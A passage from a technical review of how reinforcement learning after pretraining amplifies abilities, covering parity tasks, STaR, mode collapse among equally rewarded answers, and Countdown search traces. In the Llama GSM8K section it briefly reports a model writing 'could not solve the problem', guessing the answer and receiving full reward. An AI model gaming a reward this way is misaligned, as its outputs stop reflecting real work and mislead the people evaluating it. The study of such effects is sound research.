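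The second token is either x₁x₂, which continues a long answer, or the end marker. Answers that start with x₁ have a total probability of (1 + p)/2, of which long answers make up p. Given that the first token is x₁, the probabilities are

continue: p / ((1 + p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

stop: (1 − p)/(1 + p).

With greedy decoding, the model continues past the first token only if 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. Below that threshold, it copies the first bit and stops, and is right half the time by luck. Above it, the model writes out all the running products and is always right. The threshold is one third rather than one half because half of the short answers start with the opposite of x₁ and are ruled out once the first token is x₁.

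At p = 0.25, greedy accuracy is thus 50%, although one sample in four contains a complete and correct calculation. One could get the right answer from such a model without further training by sampling until a long answer appears, which takes four attempts on average. A majority vote would also work. Each sample is right with probability 62.5%, so a vote among 101 samples would be right more than 99% of the time. Pass@k is almost useless here, since pure guessing achieves a pass@8 of 99.6%.

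### Each round doubles the odds of a long answer

Tsilivis and colleagues use STaR for their mathematical analysis, a version of rejection fine-tuning that samples from the latest model in each round. An answer earns the reward if it is short and correct, or if it is long and every running product in it is correct, with no bonus for length.

Out of all the model's samples, a share p are long and correct, and (1 − p)/2 are short and correct. The share of long answers among those that survive the filter is

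p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p).

If the model reproduces the filtered set, p′ is its new share of long answers. The formula is the refitting rule with accuracies of 100% for long answers and 50% for short ones. The filter keeps all the long answers and half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer, p/(1 − p), double in each round. Starting from p = 0.1, the formula gives the following results.

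| Rounds of STaR | Share of long answers | Accuracy when sampling | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 55.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 59.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 65.4% | 50% |
| 3 | 47.1% | 73.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 64.0% | 82.0% | 100% |

Greedy accuracy stays at chance for two rounds and then jumps to perfect in the third, even though the share of long answers rises smoothly throughout. The third round differs only in that this share passes one third.

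Even very rare long answers reach the threshold in few rounds. The threshold is odds of one to two, so long answers need 9 rounds if they start as one in a thousand and 19 if they start as one in a million. This calculation assumes that the accuracy of each form stays constant. That was doubtful in Zhao and colleagues' experiments but is reasonable here, because long answers cannot become more than 100% accurate and the short form is too hard for the model to learn during a brief RL run.

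The same calculation explains why answers get longer. Developers have often seen this when applying RL to large reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. A common explanation is that some problems need more sequential computation than a transformer can do in one step, and a longer answer provides it. Tsilivis and colleagues accept that longer answers have this advantage, but point out that it does not explain how training makes answers longer. In the parity task, a transformer could in principle compute the answer in one step. Answers get longer because the model learned the long form much faster than the short one, so long answers are more often correct and make up a larger share of the answers that the reward reinforces.

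### What the theorems establish

Tsilivis and colleagues prove versions of these results for a simpler model than a transformer. It has a separate linear predictor for each position in the answer, plus an extra one at the second position that decides whether to stop. The first predictor receives only the input bits. Later ones also receive the tokens written so far and the products of the latest token with each input bit. They train the model with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, and a penalty on large weights.

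Theorem 1 covers pretraining for d of at least 2 and p between 0 and 3/4. The number of training steps is polynomial in d, 1/p and 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. With high probability, this training produces a model that, for every input, writes the correct long answer with probability close to p and the correct short answer with probability close to (1 − p)/2. Under greedy decoding, the model copies the first bit and stops if p is below 1/3, and otherwise gives the full correct long answer. The permitted error has to shrink as p approaches 1/3, where the probabilities of stopping and continuing are nearly equal. This may be why the transformers were hard to train near the threshold.

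Theorem 2 covers STaR with the reward that checks the whole chain, for p below 1/3. If pretraining was accurate enough, each round raises the share of long answers from its current value q to about 2q/(1 + q), which doubles the odds of a long answer. Greedy decoding becomes perfect after a number of rounds proportional to log((1 − p)/p). Errors can also double in each round, so the theorem requires ε to be at most a small constant times p/(1 − p). The total number of training steps remains polynomial in d as long as p does not shrink exponentially with d. For example, if p is 1/d², a task with 50 bits has one long answer in 2,500 and would take 11 rounds. A share of one in 2^50 would be impractical, because pretraining would need about 10^15 examples to include a single long answer.

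Each round of STaR in the proof restarts from zero weights, yet the gains accumulate because every round samples from the latest model and then trains the new model until it fits the filtered answers. The rounds of Zhao and colleagues' expert iteration may not have done both.

Tsilivis and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first theoretical separation between next-token prediction alone and next-token prediction followed by RL for models that generate one token at a time. The separation applies only to greedy decoding. By Theorem 1, the pretrained model already gives correct long answers with probability close to p, so repeated sampling would solve the task without RL.

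The linear model also cannot learn the short form, because its first predictor uses a weighted sum of the bits, and no weighted sum gives the parity of two or more bits. A transformer could learn it given enough examples, so for transformers the argument assumes that this would take impractically long. A separate lemma shows that even if a predictor can combine the products of any subsets of the bits, except the product of all of them, the best fit still gives x₁ a probability of (1 + p)/2. Any model that fits the data well without finding the full parity should therefore have the same threshold as the linear model.

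The bounds show which quantities matter and that the required training does not grow exponentially with d, but they are of little use as numerical estimates. One of them grows with the ninth power of d, which is about 2 × 10^15 for 50 bits before any other factors, while the transformers were pretrained for 50,000 steps.

Both theorems assume that the pretraining data contain correct long answers. Tsilivis and colleagues consider this a natural view of internet-scale data, even for the hardest tasks. But the experiment cannot show RL composing a new procedure, because pretraining already demonstrates the whole procedure. Testing for composition would require a model that had learned to multiply two bits and to look up a given bit, but had never seen these steps chained together.

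### Transformers trained on 50 bits

The main experiments trained small GPT-2-style transformers from random weights, using 256 new examples at each step. After 50,000 steps, or 12.8 million examples, the results closely matched the calculation. With 50 bits and p = 0.75, the model quickly reached perfect greedy accuracy. With p at 0.25, 0.1 or 0.05, greedy decoding still gave short answers, and its accuracy stayed near 50%. In every case, the share of long answers among the samples was close to p, and sampled accuracy was close to (1 + p)/2. Tsilivis and colleagues also tested many values of p with 25 bits and found that greedy accuracy rose from chance to nearly perfect as p passed about 1/3.

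For p = 0.25, they then applied RL to models that had completed 20,000 pretraining steps, using STaR, GRPO or REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method), all without a KL penalty. Greedy accuracy rose from chance to 100%, and the answers grew from 1 token to 50. The plotted runs lasted 20 RL iterations. GRPO and REINFORCE each used 64 sequences per iteration, or 1,280 in total, compared with 5.1 million during pretraining. STaR needed 3,200 per iteration.

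GRPO and REINFORCE succeeded even when rewarded only for a correct final token. STaR became unstable with the same reward at high sampling temperatures. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this to the sparse reward and the lack of any negative signal for wrong answers. Parity makes the problem especially severe because two errors in a chain cancel out. If each of the 50 steps goes wrong 5% of the time, only about 8% of long answers contain no errors, but another 43% contain an even number of errors and still end with the right bit. STaR would train on these flawed answers too.

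RL can also start too early. Tsilivis and colleagues started GRPO after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps of pretraining and found that an early start could make the answers longer without making them reliably correct. RL needed more pretraining to succeed when long answers were rarer. With p = 0.1, it mostly succeeded after 20,000 steps of pretraining. With p = 0.05, it was unreliable after 20,000 steps and succeeded more often after 50,000.

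The number of long examples may explain this pattern better than the number of steps. At p = 0.05, the model had seen about 256,000 long answers after 20,000 steps and 640,000 after 50,000. At p = 0.1, it had seen about 512,000 after 20,000 steps. This fits the mathematics, in which rare long answers add only a few rounds of RL but greatly increase the pretraining needed to learn the long form. Bansal and colleagues also ran RL from successive checkpoints of a model trained on more realistic data.

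With 11 or 12 bits, pretraining alone was sometimes enough for the model to give correct short answers, though with 12 bits this happened in only one of three runs within 100,000 steps. Between 6 and 12 bits, the number of examples that RL saved seemed to grow exponentially with the number of bits. These small cases are a weaker guide to how transformers learn parity, because the model could memorise the answers. Eleven bits have only 2,048 combinations, so each one appears thousands of times in millions of training examples.

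### Partial and noisy working

Another experiment added answers of medium length, which skip every second running product. Each step then means multiplying by two input bits instead of one, so this form is harder to learn than the long form but much easier than the short one. With 15 bits, 10% long answers and 10% medium ones, sampled accuracy rose during pretraining from 50% to 55% when the model learned the long form, and later to 60% when it learned the medium form.

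The length of the final answers depended on when RL began. When it began after 5,000 pretraining steps, the model ended up writing almost only long answers. When it began after 50,000, the model wrote a mixture of long and medium answers. Both kinds were now 100% accurate, so the reward favored neither.

Tsilivis and colleagues then subtracted a length penalty from the reward, equal to 0.4 times the length of the answer divided by the number of bits. RL from the later checkpoint produced an accurate model that wrote shorter answers. RL from the earlier checkpoint failed, which they attribute to the model not having learned the medium form yet. The penalty also removes most of the long form's advantage. A correct long answer earns about 0.6 and a one-token guess about 0.47 on average, compared with 1 and 0.5 without the penalty. Penalising length too early could therefore suppress the model's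 only reliable method.

Errors in the pretraining data can keep an ability from showing up even in sampled answers. In one version, each running product had a 10% chance of having the wrong sign, and later products were calculated from the wrong value. After 50 such steps, the final token is right almost exactly half the time, so a model that reproduces the data scores about 50% whether it writes long or short answers. RL still reached high accuracy with some combinations of algorithm and temperature.

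Tsilivis and colleagues leave the explanation for future work, but the probabilities at each step suggest one. At every step of a long answer, the correct token is nine times as likely as the wrong one. Once it had started a long answer, a model that always chose the likelier token would make no mistakes, whereas only about 0.5% of sampled 50-step chains would be error-free. The model's next-token probabilities contain the procedure, but neither kind of accuracy test on the base model would reveal it. RL may work by making the likelier token at each step even more likely.

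### Multiplying long numbers

Parity is unusual because a model could in principle solve it in a single step. Multiplying long numbers seems to require more sequential work. Tsilivis and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from random weights to multiply two 4-digit, 5-digit or 7-digit numbers. In each dataset of 808,000 examples, a share p included the steps of the method taught in schools, and the rest gave only the answer.

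The product of two 5-digit numbers has up to ten digits, so a guess has roughly a one in 10 billion chance of being right. Sampled accuracy should therefore be about p instead of (1 + p)/2, and in some runs it did jump to about that level. The threshold for greedy decoding also moved, from 1/3 to about 1/2, because of the format of the examples. Short answers begin with a marker that introduces the result, while long ones begin with digits of the working. The first token therefore already separates the two forms, and greedy decoding follows the more common one.

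Under the refitting rule, one round should be nearly enough, because almost every correct answer is long. GRPO with an outcome reward did improve models quickly in most settings, if the checkpoint had already learned something about the task. With p at 0.1 or 0.25, greedy accuracy could rise from about 0% to 100%. Tsilivis and colleagues describe the ability as appearing "almost absent during pre-training", which fairly describes the greedy scores, but the sampled scores show that several of these models could already multiply.

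In the hardest setting, 7-digit numbers with p = 0.1, none of the three models learned the long form, even after 38 hours of training on a GPU. The training set contained about 80,000 worked examples, which the models saw 50 times each. RL then failed as well. Without a working long form, the chance of a correct guess was about one in 10^14, so RL had essentially no correct answers to reinforce.

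One apparent failure was a measurement error. Some early 4-digit checkpoints with p = 0.5 learned during RL to give the right product but not to stop after it. The reward accepted these answers, but the test program counted them as wrong.

### Llama models and unknown pretraining data

The final experiments used Meta's Llama models, whose pretraining data Tsilivis and colleagues did not control. They split the GSM8K training problems into two halves and removed the worked reasoning from about 95% of the solutions in the first half. They ran SFT on that half with the 3-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2, then GRPO on the second half, giving most of the reward for a correct final answer and a little for using the required format.

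After one pass of SFT, the model mostly skipped the reasoning and guessed. Where the reasoning should have gone, it wrote dates, ellipses or a copy of the placeholder text from the instructions. In one case it wrote "could not solve the problem", guessed the right number and received the full reward. After about 60 RL steps, some answers contained real reasoning. After about 120, most were long, correct and similar in style to the few worked solutions from SFT. Accuracy quickly reached that of a model whose SFT data included all the reasoning.

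Up to this point, the results resemble the parity experiments, but accuracy and length then kept rising, and after several thousand steps the answers no longer resembled the SFT solutions. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that RL first drew on the worked solutions from SFT and later on Llama's original pretraining. Their control runs support this. When they removed the reasoning from every SFT example, RL from two of the checkpoints still reached good accuracy, and the answers did not get longer. Under the parity formula, a model with no long answers in its data should not improve, so these models must have used something they learned before SFT.

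The 5% figure therefore measures only how much worked reasoning was in the SFT data, not how much the model had seen overall. Even in the early phase, it is unclear whether RL amplified the style of the few worked solutions or restored a tendency to show working that Llama had before SFT trained it to guess.

The results on MATH are even harder to interpret. Tsilivis and colleagues used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters that Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and they believe this earlier training relied heavily on MATH. Models with less worked reasoning in their SFT data gained the most from RL relative to their starting accuracy, as the parity results would suggest. After RL, some answers followed the style of the SFT solutions, while others departed from it completely. The runs eventually collapsed, probably because of a high learning rate, and the published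 curves stop before the collapse.

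## When several outputs earn the same reward, which one survives

Parity models that had mastered both long and medium answers kept producing both, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models nearly always settled on one mathematics format. Both idealised rules would leave the relative shares of equally accurate answers unchanged, but ordinary policy-gradient training does not follow them. If every answer has its own adjustable score, training favours whichever correct answer is already more common. In a transformer, where all answers share the same weights, the answer that comes to dominate can depend on something other than how common each one already is.

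### How the more common answer gains

Take one question and a model that stores a separate score z for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k). Let R be the average reward, Σ p_k r_k. Its gradient is

∂R/∂z_i = p_i (r_i − R),

and exact policy-gradient training moves each score at this rate. The log of p₁/p₂ is simply z₁ − z₂, so if answers 1 and 2 both earn a reward of 1,

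d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁(1 − R) − p₂(1 − R) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − R).

With rewards of 0 and 1, the last factor is the error rate, so the more common answer gains on the other as long as the model makes any errors. This happens because the model samples the more common answer more often, which gives it more of the updates.

Suppose the two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and wrong answers make up the other 0.4. Both idealised rules keep the ratio at 2 to 1, so a model that stopped making errors would end at 66.7% and 33.3%. Under the exact gradient, the log of this ratio initially rises by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per unit of training time (the number of steps times the learning rate). If we treat the wrong answers as a single output, the equations give the following path.

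| Ratio of the correct answers | Commoner | Rarer | Wrong | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 65.8% | 21.9% | 12.3% | 6 |
| 5 | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% | 22 |
| 10 | 90.3% | 9.0% | 0.6% | 96 |
| 20 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 395 |

The rarer answer gains a little at first, while there are still many errors to replace, and then shrinks toward zero. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses the variable v = exp(−z), which falls at the same speed for all equally rewarded answers. The gap between the two answers' values of v therefore stays constant, and their ratio grows without limit as the smaller value approaches zero. The ratio grows slowly because the errors that drive its growth are disappearing, and late in training, doubling it takes about four times as long.

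*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same kind of drift for GRPO and tests it on a toy model with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one took over in all five runs. The same happened from a starting ratio of 1.5:1.2:1. When the three started equal, one still took over in every run, but which one varied by chance. The first output took over in three runs and each of the others in one. An equal split is an unstable equilibrium of the exact equation, and uneven sampling is enough to upset it.

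When rewards differ, the log-ratio changes at p₁(r₁ − R) − p₂(r₂ − R), so a common answer can gain on a slightly better one. Suppose one format has a 60% share and is right 48% of the time, another has a 30% share and is right 50% of the time, and the remaining outputs are always wrong. The refitting rule favours the second format, but the gradient initially favours the first. The better option eventually wins, but this can take a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives a three-option example in which training from an unlucky start drifted towards an inferior option and needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape. This might explain why one of Zhao and colleagues' models settled on the more common but less accurate of two code formats, provided the gap in accuracy was small.

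### Is the objective to blame?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same law. They argue from it that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximises average reward, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or algorithm.

The law is correct, but this conclusion seems too strong. Lochab and colleagues prove that every way of dividing the probability among correct answers is optimal under the objective, so the preference for one answer comes from the update. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) describes an alternative update, the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. Each score then moves at r_i − R, without the factor p_i, so the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers stays the same. Sinha and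 colleagues also say that this ratio grows exponentially under the ordinary gradient, but that would require a constant advantage, and a correct answer's advantage shrinks as errors disappear.

A KL penalty also changes the outcome, because the optimal policy then keeps equally rewarded outputs in their starting ratio. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, still count this as a form of collapse. If the base model strongly prefers one correct answer, so does the optimal policy, and weakening the penalty does not make the other correct answers more likely relative to it. Sinha and colleagues have a different complaint, that training makes the imbalance larger.

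### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Sinha and colleagues' remedy is inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by its current probability and so cancels the factor p_i in the update. The log-ratio of two answers then changes at

(r₁ − r₂) − (p₁ − p₂)S,

where S is the sum of the rewards of all possible answers. For equal rewards only the second term remains, and it pulls the two probabilities together. In the example, S is 2, the log-ratio initially falls at 0.4, and the correct answers end at 50% each. With graded rewards, the final shares are proportional to reward. An answer worth half as much keeps half as large a share, so the method gives up some average reward in exchange for variety.

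Their version of GRPO estimates each outcome's probability by counting how often it occurs in a group. If ten rollouts contain the common answer four times and the rarer one twice, each copy of the common answer receives a reward of 2.5 and each copy of the rarer one receives 5, so the total for each answer is 10. A minimum value for the estimated frequency prevents extreme rewards.

The clearest demonstration uses a small grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. GRPO ended up going to the first almost every time, even with a bonus for randomness. The scaled version kept visiting both but used only a few of the routes to each.

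Sinha and colleagues also trained a public model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on puzzles with several valid solutions. They measured what share of those solutions the model found when sampled repeatedly.

| Puzzle | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

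In a drug-design task with 10,000 reward evaluations, the method found 7,371 distinct molecules above a reward threshold, compared with 5,695 for an established RL method.

These are large gains, but they depend on good frequency estimates. With groups of four, recovery on the causal puzzles was 17.6%, hardly better than ordinary GRPO. The 43.9% in the table is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency. The method also needs a program that detects whether two outputs are the same outcome, which is easy for graphs and molecules but much harder for prose solutions to a mathematics problem.

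### A task in which two tokens always tie

The derivation gives each answer a separate score, but a transformer computes all its scores from shared weights. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, studied how this sharing affects outputs that earn the same reward, using small transformers whose pretraining data they generated themselves.

The data come from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose underlying state is never shown directly. In the main experiment, the state has two independent parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable, each of which occasionally changes. Every token combines a noisy symbol for the task variable (say A, B or C) with a noisy symbol for the nuisance variable (say 0 or 1), so there are six possible tokens, from A0 to C1. Li and colleagues pretrained four-layer transformers from random weights on streams of 64 tokens until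 the models predicted the next token almost as well as an exact calculation could.

In post-training, the model reads a stream up to a query marker and outputs one token made of a letter and a digit, such as A0. It earns a reward of 1 if the letter matches the hidden task variable. The digit is a nuisance symbol that doesn't affect the reward, so A0 and A1 always earn the same. The base model gives them different probabilities, however, because recent digits help to predict the next one. A0 is more likely after a run of zeros, and A1 is more likely after a run of ones.

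Without a KL penalty, these preferences grew stronger for the first few hundred steps, but the model then began to favour one digit whatever the history. This contradicted the prediction Li and colleagues had recorded before the runs, which was that RL would strengthen each preference separately, as it would if the histories were independent.

The measure is the slope of the two tied tokens' log-odds after training against their log-odds before training, taken across many histories. A slope of 1 means the model kept its original preferences, a higher slope means it strengthened them, and a slope of 0 means its preferences no longer depend on the history. Under GRPO the slope peaked between 1.09 and 1.18, fell below 1 before the reward levelled off, and ended between 0.39 and 0.51.

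### The winner is fixed before RL begins

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three pretrained models and two ways of calculating the gradient, using eight random seeds for each pairing, for a total of 48 runs. They recorded which of the two tokens won for each combination of model, letter and gradient method. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the same token won with all eight seeds.

The winning digit matched the base model's average preference in only five of nine cases. These preferences were probably slight, because the two digits play interchangeable roles in the data, but under the simple law the preferred digit should still have had the advantage. The 18 combinations are not independent, since all three letters in a given model generally ended up with the same digit. The result shows that the RL seed hardly matters, but three pretrained models are too few to show much about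 how pretraining determines the digit.

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the same law. For a single history, their formula for the push on two tied tokens reduces to (p₁ − p₂)(1 − R). In their simplified model, the network's internal features are fixed and only a final linear layer learns. Because histories share that layer's weights, each history's push spreads to the others in proportion to how similar their features are.

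Suppose one history has log-odds of +1 in favour of digit 0 and another has −1. Training pushes each history towards the digit it already favours, in proportion to the gap between the two tokens' probabilities. That gap is proportional to tanh(log-odds/2), so the pushes are +0.46 and −0.46, and they cancel. If a slight asymmetry in the network raises both log-odds by 0.1, the pushes become +0.50 and −0.42. Their sum is now positive, which shifts both histories further towards digit 0 and makes the next net push larger. This shared shift grows exponentially as long as the model still makes errors, whereas the separate preferences grow only at a steady rate. In these transformers, the shared shift initially grew about 10,000 times as fast as the separate preferences, so a tiny asymmetry left by pretraining can decide which digit survives. The theory also predicts that a shift to the same digit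 for all three letters will grow fastest, as it did in most runs.

Several further runs test this account. The first replaced GRPO's sampled rewards with the exact expected reward. Collapse became more complete, with final slopes between 0.11 and 0.16, and the favoured token was the same as under GRPO for every model and letter. Sampling noise therefore cannot be the main cause here, although it broke the tie in Lochab and colleagues' toy model.

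When Li and colleagues trained only the final layer, the model did not collapse within 5,000 steps, and the fixed-feature equations predicted its path with no fitted parameters. This strongly supports the equations, but only where their assumption of fixed features holds. In the full runs, the features also changed, and the collapse depended on that change. The number of trainable weights does not seem to explain the difference, because models trained with low-rank adapters, a small set of extra weights throughout the network, collapsed in all nine runs.

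The one exception among the 18 combinations was one letter in one model under GRPO, where the shared shift grew slowly and two of the eight seeds ended with the other token. With the exact gradient, all eight seeds ended with the same token for that letter too. Sampling noise apparently matters when the initial asymmetry is very small.

Information about the nuisance variable mostly survived collapse. After GRPO without a KL penalty, a linear probe could recover the part relevant to the next token about 97% as well as before, but the model no longer used it to choose the digit. With a KL penalty of 0.04, the model kept using it, and the slope was between 0.96 and 1.00 in all 12 runs. The change from collapse to preservation occurred at a penalty between 0.003 and 0.02. Zhao and colleagues' default of 0.001 is below this range, and the 0.01 that preserved some prose under PPO is within it,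 though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

### Which conclusions need separate outputs

Correct answers earn the same reward however a model stores its scores. The ratio at the KL optimum doesn't depend on how scores are stored either, provided the model is flexible enough to reach that optimum. But the claim that the more common answer must win holds only if scores are stored separately. Lochab and colleagues' argument that an answer too rare to be sampled cannot recover also depends on separate scores, because in a shared network an update from another question might raise that answer's probability.

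Shared weights do not always lead to a single surviving output either. In two other hidden Markov tasks, where the two growth rates were closer, some pretrained models strengthened their separate preferences and others partly collapsed. Runs that started from the same pretrained model had similar results.

Li and colleagues also gave the main task to two public Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and wrote the six tokens as letters in the prompt. GRPO without a KL penalty strengthened the models' existing preferences ten- to twentyfold, and no run collapsed into producing the same letter for every history. The law for separate outputs therefore describes these larger models better than it does the small transformers. Neither the length of training nor the choice of trainable weights explains the difference, and Li and colleagues leave its cause open.

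## Learning to search in the Countdown number game

In the experiments described so far, the pretraining data mostly showed solutions that went straight to an answer. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) instead pretrained a model on complete records of searches, including the dead ends, and then applied RL. Simple programs wrote all the searches, so the researchers could check whether the finished model solved puzzles that those programs could not. The paper was an early use of the from-scratch design. Its scores are now out of date, but later studies have kept the game and much of the method.

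### A search written out as text

In Countdown, the player gets four numbers and must combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each exactly once, to reach a target. Each step replaces two numbers with one result. There are 24 possible first steps (six pairs times four operations), then 12, then 4, for 1,152 sequences in all.

Suppose the numbers are 2, 5, 7 and 30, and the target is 24. In simplified wording, a search might read:

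```
Target 24, numbers 2, 5, 7, 30
Try 7 - 5 = 2, leaving 2, 2, 30
    Try 2 + 2 = 4, leaving 4, 30
        30 - 4 = 26, not 24
        30 + 4 = 34, not 24
Go back to 2, 5, 7, 30
Try 5 + 7 = 12, leaving 2, 12, 30
    Try 12 / 2 = 6, leaving 6, 30
        30 - 6 = 24, solved
```

The clean solution has three steps: 5 + 7 = 12, 12 / 2 = 6 and 30 − 6 = 24. Real traces are much longer than this example. When Gandhi and colleagues' pretrained model solved a puzzle, it visited about 75 states (sets of remaining numbers) on average.

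Twelve search programs generated 500,000 traces. Two were depth-first, meaning they followed one line of calculation to its end before trying another. The other ten were breadth-first and kept only the best one to five options at each level. Each program ranked its options by one of two rules of thumb. The "sum" rule compares the remaining numbers with the target, and the "multiply" rule compares them with the target's factors. The traces don't show these rankings, so the model has to infer them from the order of the search. The programs discarded unpromising branches, sometimes including the correct one, and only about 57% of the traces reached a solution.

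### Full searches against clean solutions

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250M-parameter transformer from random weights on these traces, and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles. On new puzzles with targets that had appeared in training, the search model solved 51.3% and the clean-solution model 25.7%, even though the search model's training data contained far fewer solved puzzles.

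The comparison favours the search model, because it can test dozens of combinations in one trace, while a clean solution contains only one. The clean data also contained errors. Moon, Park and Song (2024) found in *Guided Stream of Search* that the original code mishandled puzzles with a repeated number and produced some invalid solutions.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving two 17M-parameter models equal computation at test time. The direct model, trained on clean solutions, could sample several answers for each long trace the search model produced, and it did better on Countdown. On hard Sudoku puzzles, which need many more steps, the search model did better in the same comparison with 38M-parameter models. Search traces are therefore not always the better pretraining data, at least before RL.

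### Improving the search model

Gandhi and colleagues tried two methods to improve the pretrained model. In each of three rounds of STaR, they collected 100,000 correct traces and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on them. The other method was advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), which uses a value function, as PPO does. The reward depended on the trace's correctness and length.

For a token a that follows the text s, APA minimises

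(log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s) − A/λ)²,

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference model, A is the token's advantage and λ sets how strongly the reference holds the model back. The loss is zero when π = π_ref · exp(A/λ). This has the same form as the KL rule, with the advantage in place of the reward.

Validation accuracy stopped rising after about 4,000 steps. Gandhi and colleagues then made the current model the new reference and continued training. They did this three times in total before accuracy stopped improving. With their λ of 2, a token whose advantage stayed at 0.5 would have its probability multiplied by about 1.28 in each of the four stages, or about 2.7 overall. A single stage with λ = 0.5 would have the same effect. This is a rough estimate because advantages change during training, but it is consistent with the researchers' view that resetting the reference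 amounts to weakening the penalty.

| Model | Accuracy, familiar targets | Accuracy, new targets | Arithmetic errors per trace | States visited when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on searches | 51.3% | 49.0% | 2.25 | 75.0 |
| After STaR | 55.6% | 53.3% | 1.93 | 66.2 |
| After APA | 56.5% | 54.2% | 0.67 | 64.7 |

The last two columns show results for familiar targets. APA gained 5.3 points on these, although the paper's text puts the gain at about 6%. Better arithmetic probably explains little of the gain, because APA removed 70% of the arithmetic errors and STaR only 14%, yet their accuracies differ by less than a point. Both methods made successful searches shorter, which suggests that the models tried promising branches earlier.

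### The puzzles that the programs had failed to solve

According to the abstract of *Stream of Search*, the fine-tuned models solve 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the search programs can solve. The 36% is a share of 10,000 training puzzles whose traces had failed when the researchers generated the dataset. Each puzzle had one trace, so "unsolved" means that the program assigned to it had failed. Another of the 12 programs might have solved it easily.

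Gandhi and colleagues also tested the models on 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve. The fine-tuned models solved about 4%. Both percentages are success rates after fine-tuning, so they do not show how much RL contributed.

Even the 4% need not involve a new strategy. Each program applies one ranking rule throughout its search. If the correct first step ranks highly only under the multiply rule and the correct second step only under the sum rule, every program may discard the solution. A model that switched rules halfway would find it using only rules demonstrated in its training data. Switching rules would be a modest form of composition, but the pretrained model may already have been doing it, since the states it visited overlapped by at most 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, with those of any single program.

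The analysis of search behaviour fits a change in the mixture of existing rules fairly well. After training with either method, the models visited more of the states favoured by the multiply rule. The APA model also overlapped less with the programs in general, which Gandhi and colleagues take as a sign that it may have found new heuristics. But a search that switches between rules would also overlap less with every program that uses only one. The overlap score cannot distinguish a new rule from a new combination of old ones, so the researchers are cautious in claiming discovery.

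### Putting correct steps into failed searches

STaR can learn only from puzzles that the model sometimes solves. Moon and colleagues used known solutions to get around this limit. The pretrained model could finish 73% of training puzzles when given the correct first step, and 92% when given two steps. But the resulting traces were unlike anything the model would normally write, and fine-tuning on them risked damaging its ability to search.

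Moon and colleagues inserted hints into failed searches. In the example above, suppose the model had tried 7 − 5 and then 30 − 7 without success. The program replaces one of these attempts with 5 + 7 = 12, deletes everything after it and lets the model continue. If the model fails again, the program inserts the next correct step in the same way. The finished trace looks as though the model had found the solution itself after a few failed attempts. They fine-tuned on the successful traces and then ran PPO.

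| 250M model | Familiar targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on searches | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| PPO | 65.1% | 65.9% |
| Guided fine-tuning, then PPO | 74.8% | 73.3% |

The starting accuracy is higher than Gandhi and colleagues' mainly because the transformer architecture is different. Guided fine-tuning raised accuracy by about 13 points, and the PPO that followed raised it by about 6 more. Running STaR before PPO gave about the same accuracy as PPO alone. This makes sense if STaR and PPO both reweight searches that the model can already produce, while the guided traces add solutions from outside the model.

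The choice of RL algorithm also mattered. On the original architecture and data, PPO reached 60.2% with 25,600 rollouts, while APA reached 56.5% with 64,000. Most of PPO's improvement over APA came from estimating the expected reward only at the end of each line of the trace, which cut the number of decision points by more than 95%. Gandhi and colleagues' 5-point gain therefore understates what RL could do with their model. Moon and colleagues measured accuracy only with greedy decoding, so their results do not show whether pass@k also rose.

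### GRPO after search traces or direct solutions

Qin and colleagues applied GRPO to both their Countdown models, using the same puzzles as in pretraining. Before GRPO, the search model solved 102 of 200 test puzzles (51%) with a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. Afterwards it solved nearly 70%, and it also improved at every shorter length.

After GRPO, the direct model became much better at answering in one attempt, solving 82 of the 200 puzzles (41%, although the paper also gives 42.5%). It had already solved all 82 within 64 attempts before GRPO. Its answers also became less varied, and it lost much of the benefit of repeated sampling. This is a clear case of amplification, in which pass@1 rises while pass@k falls.

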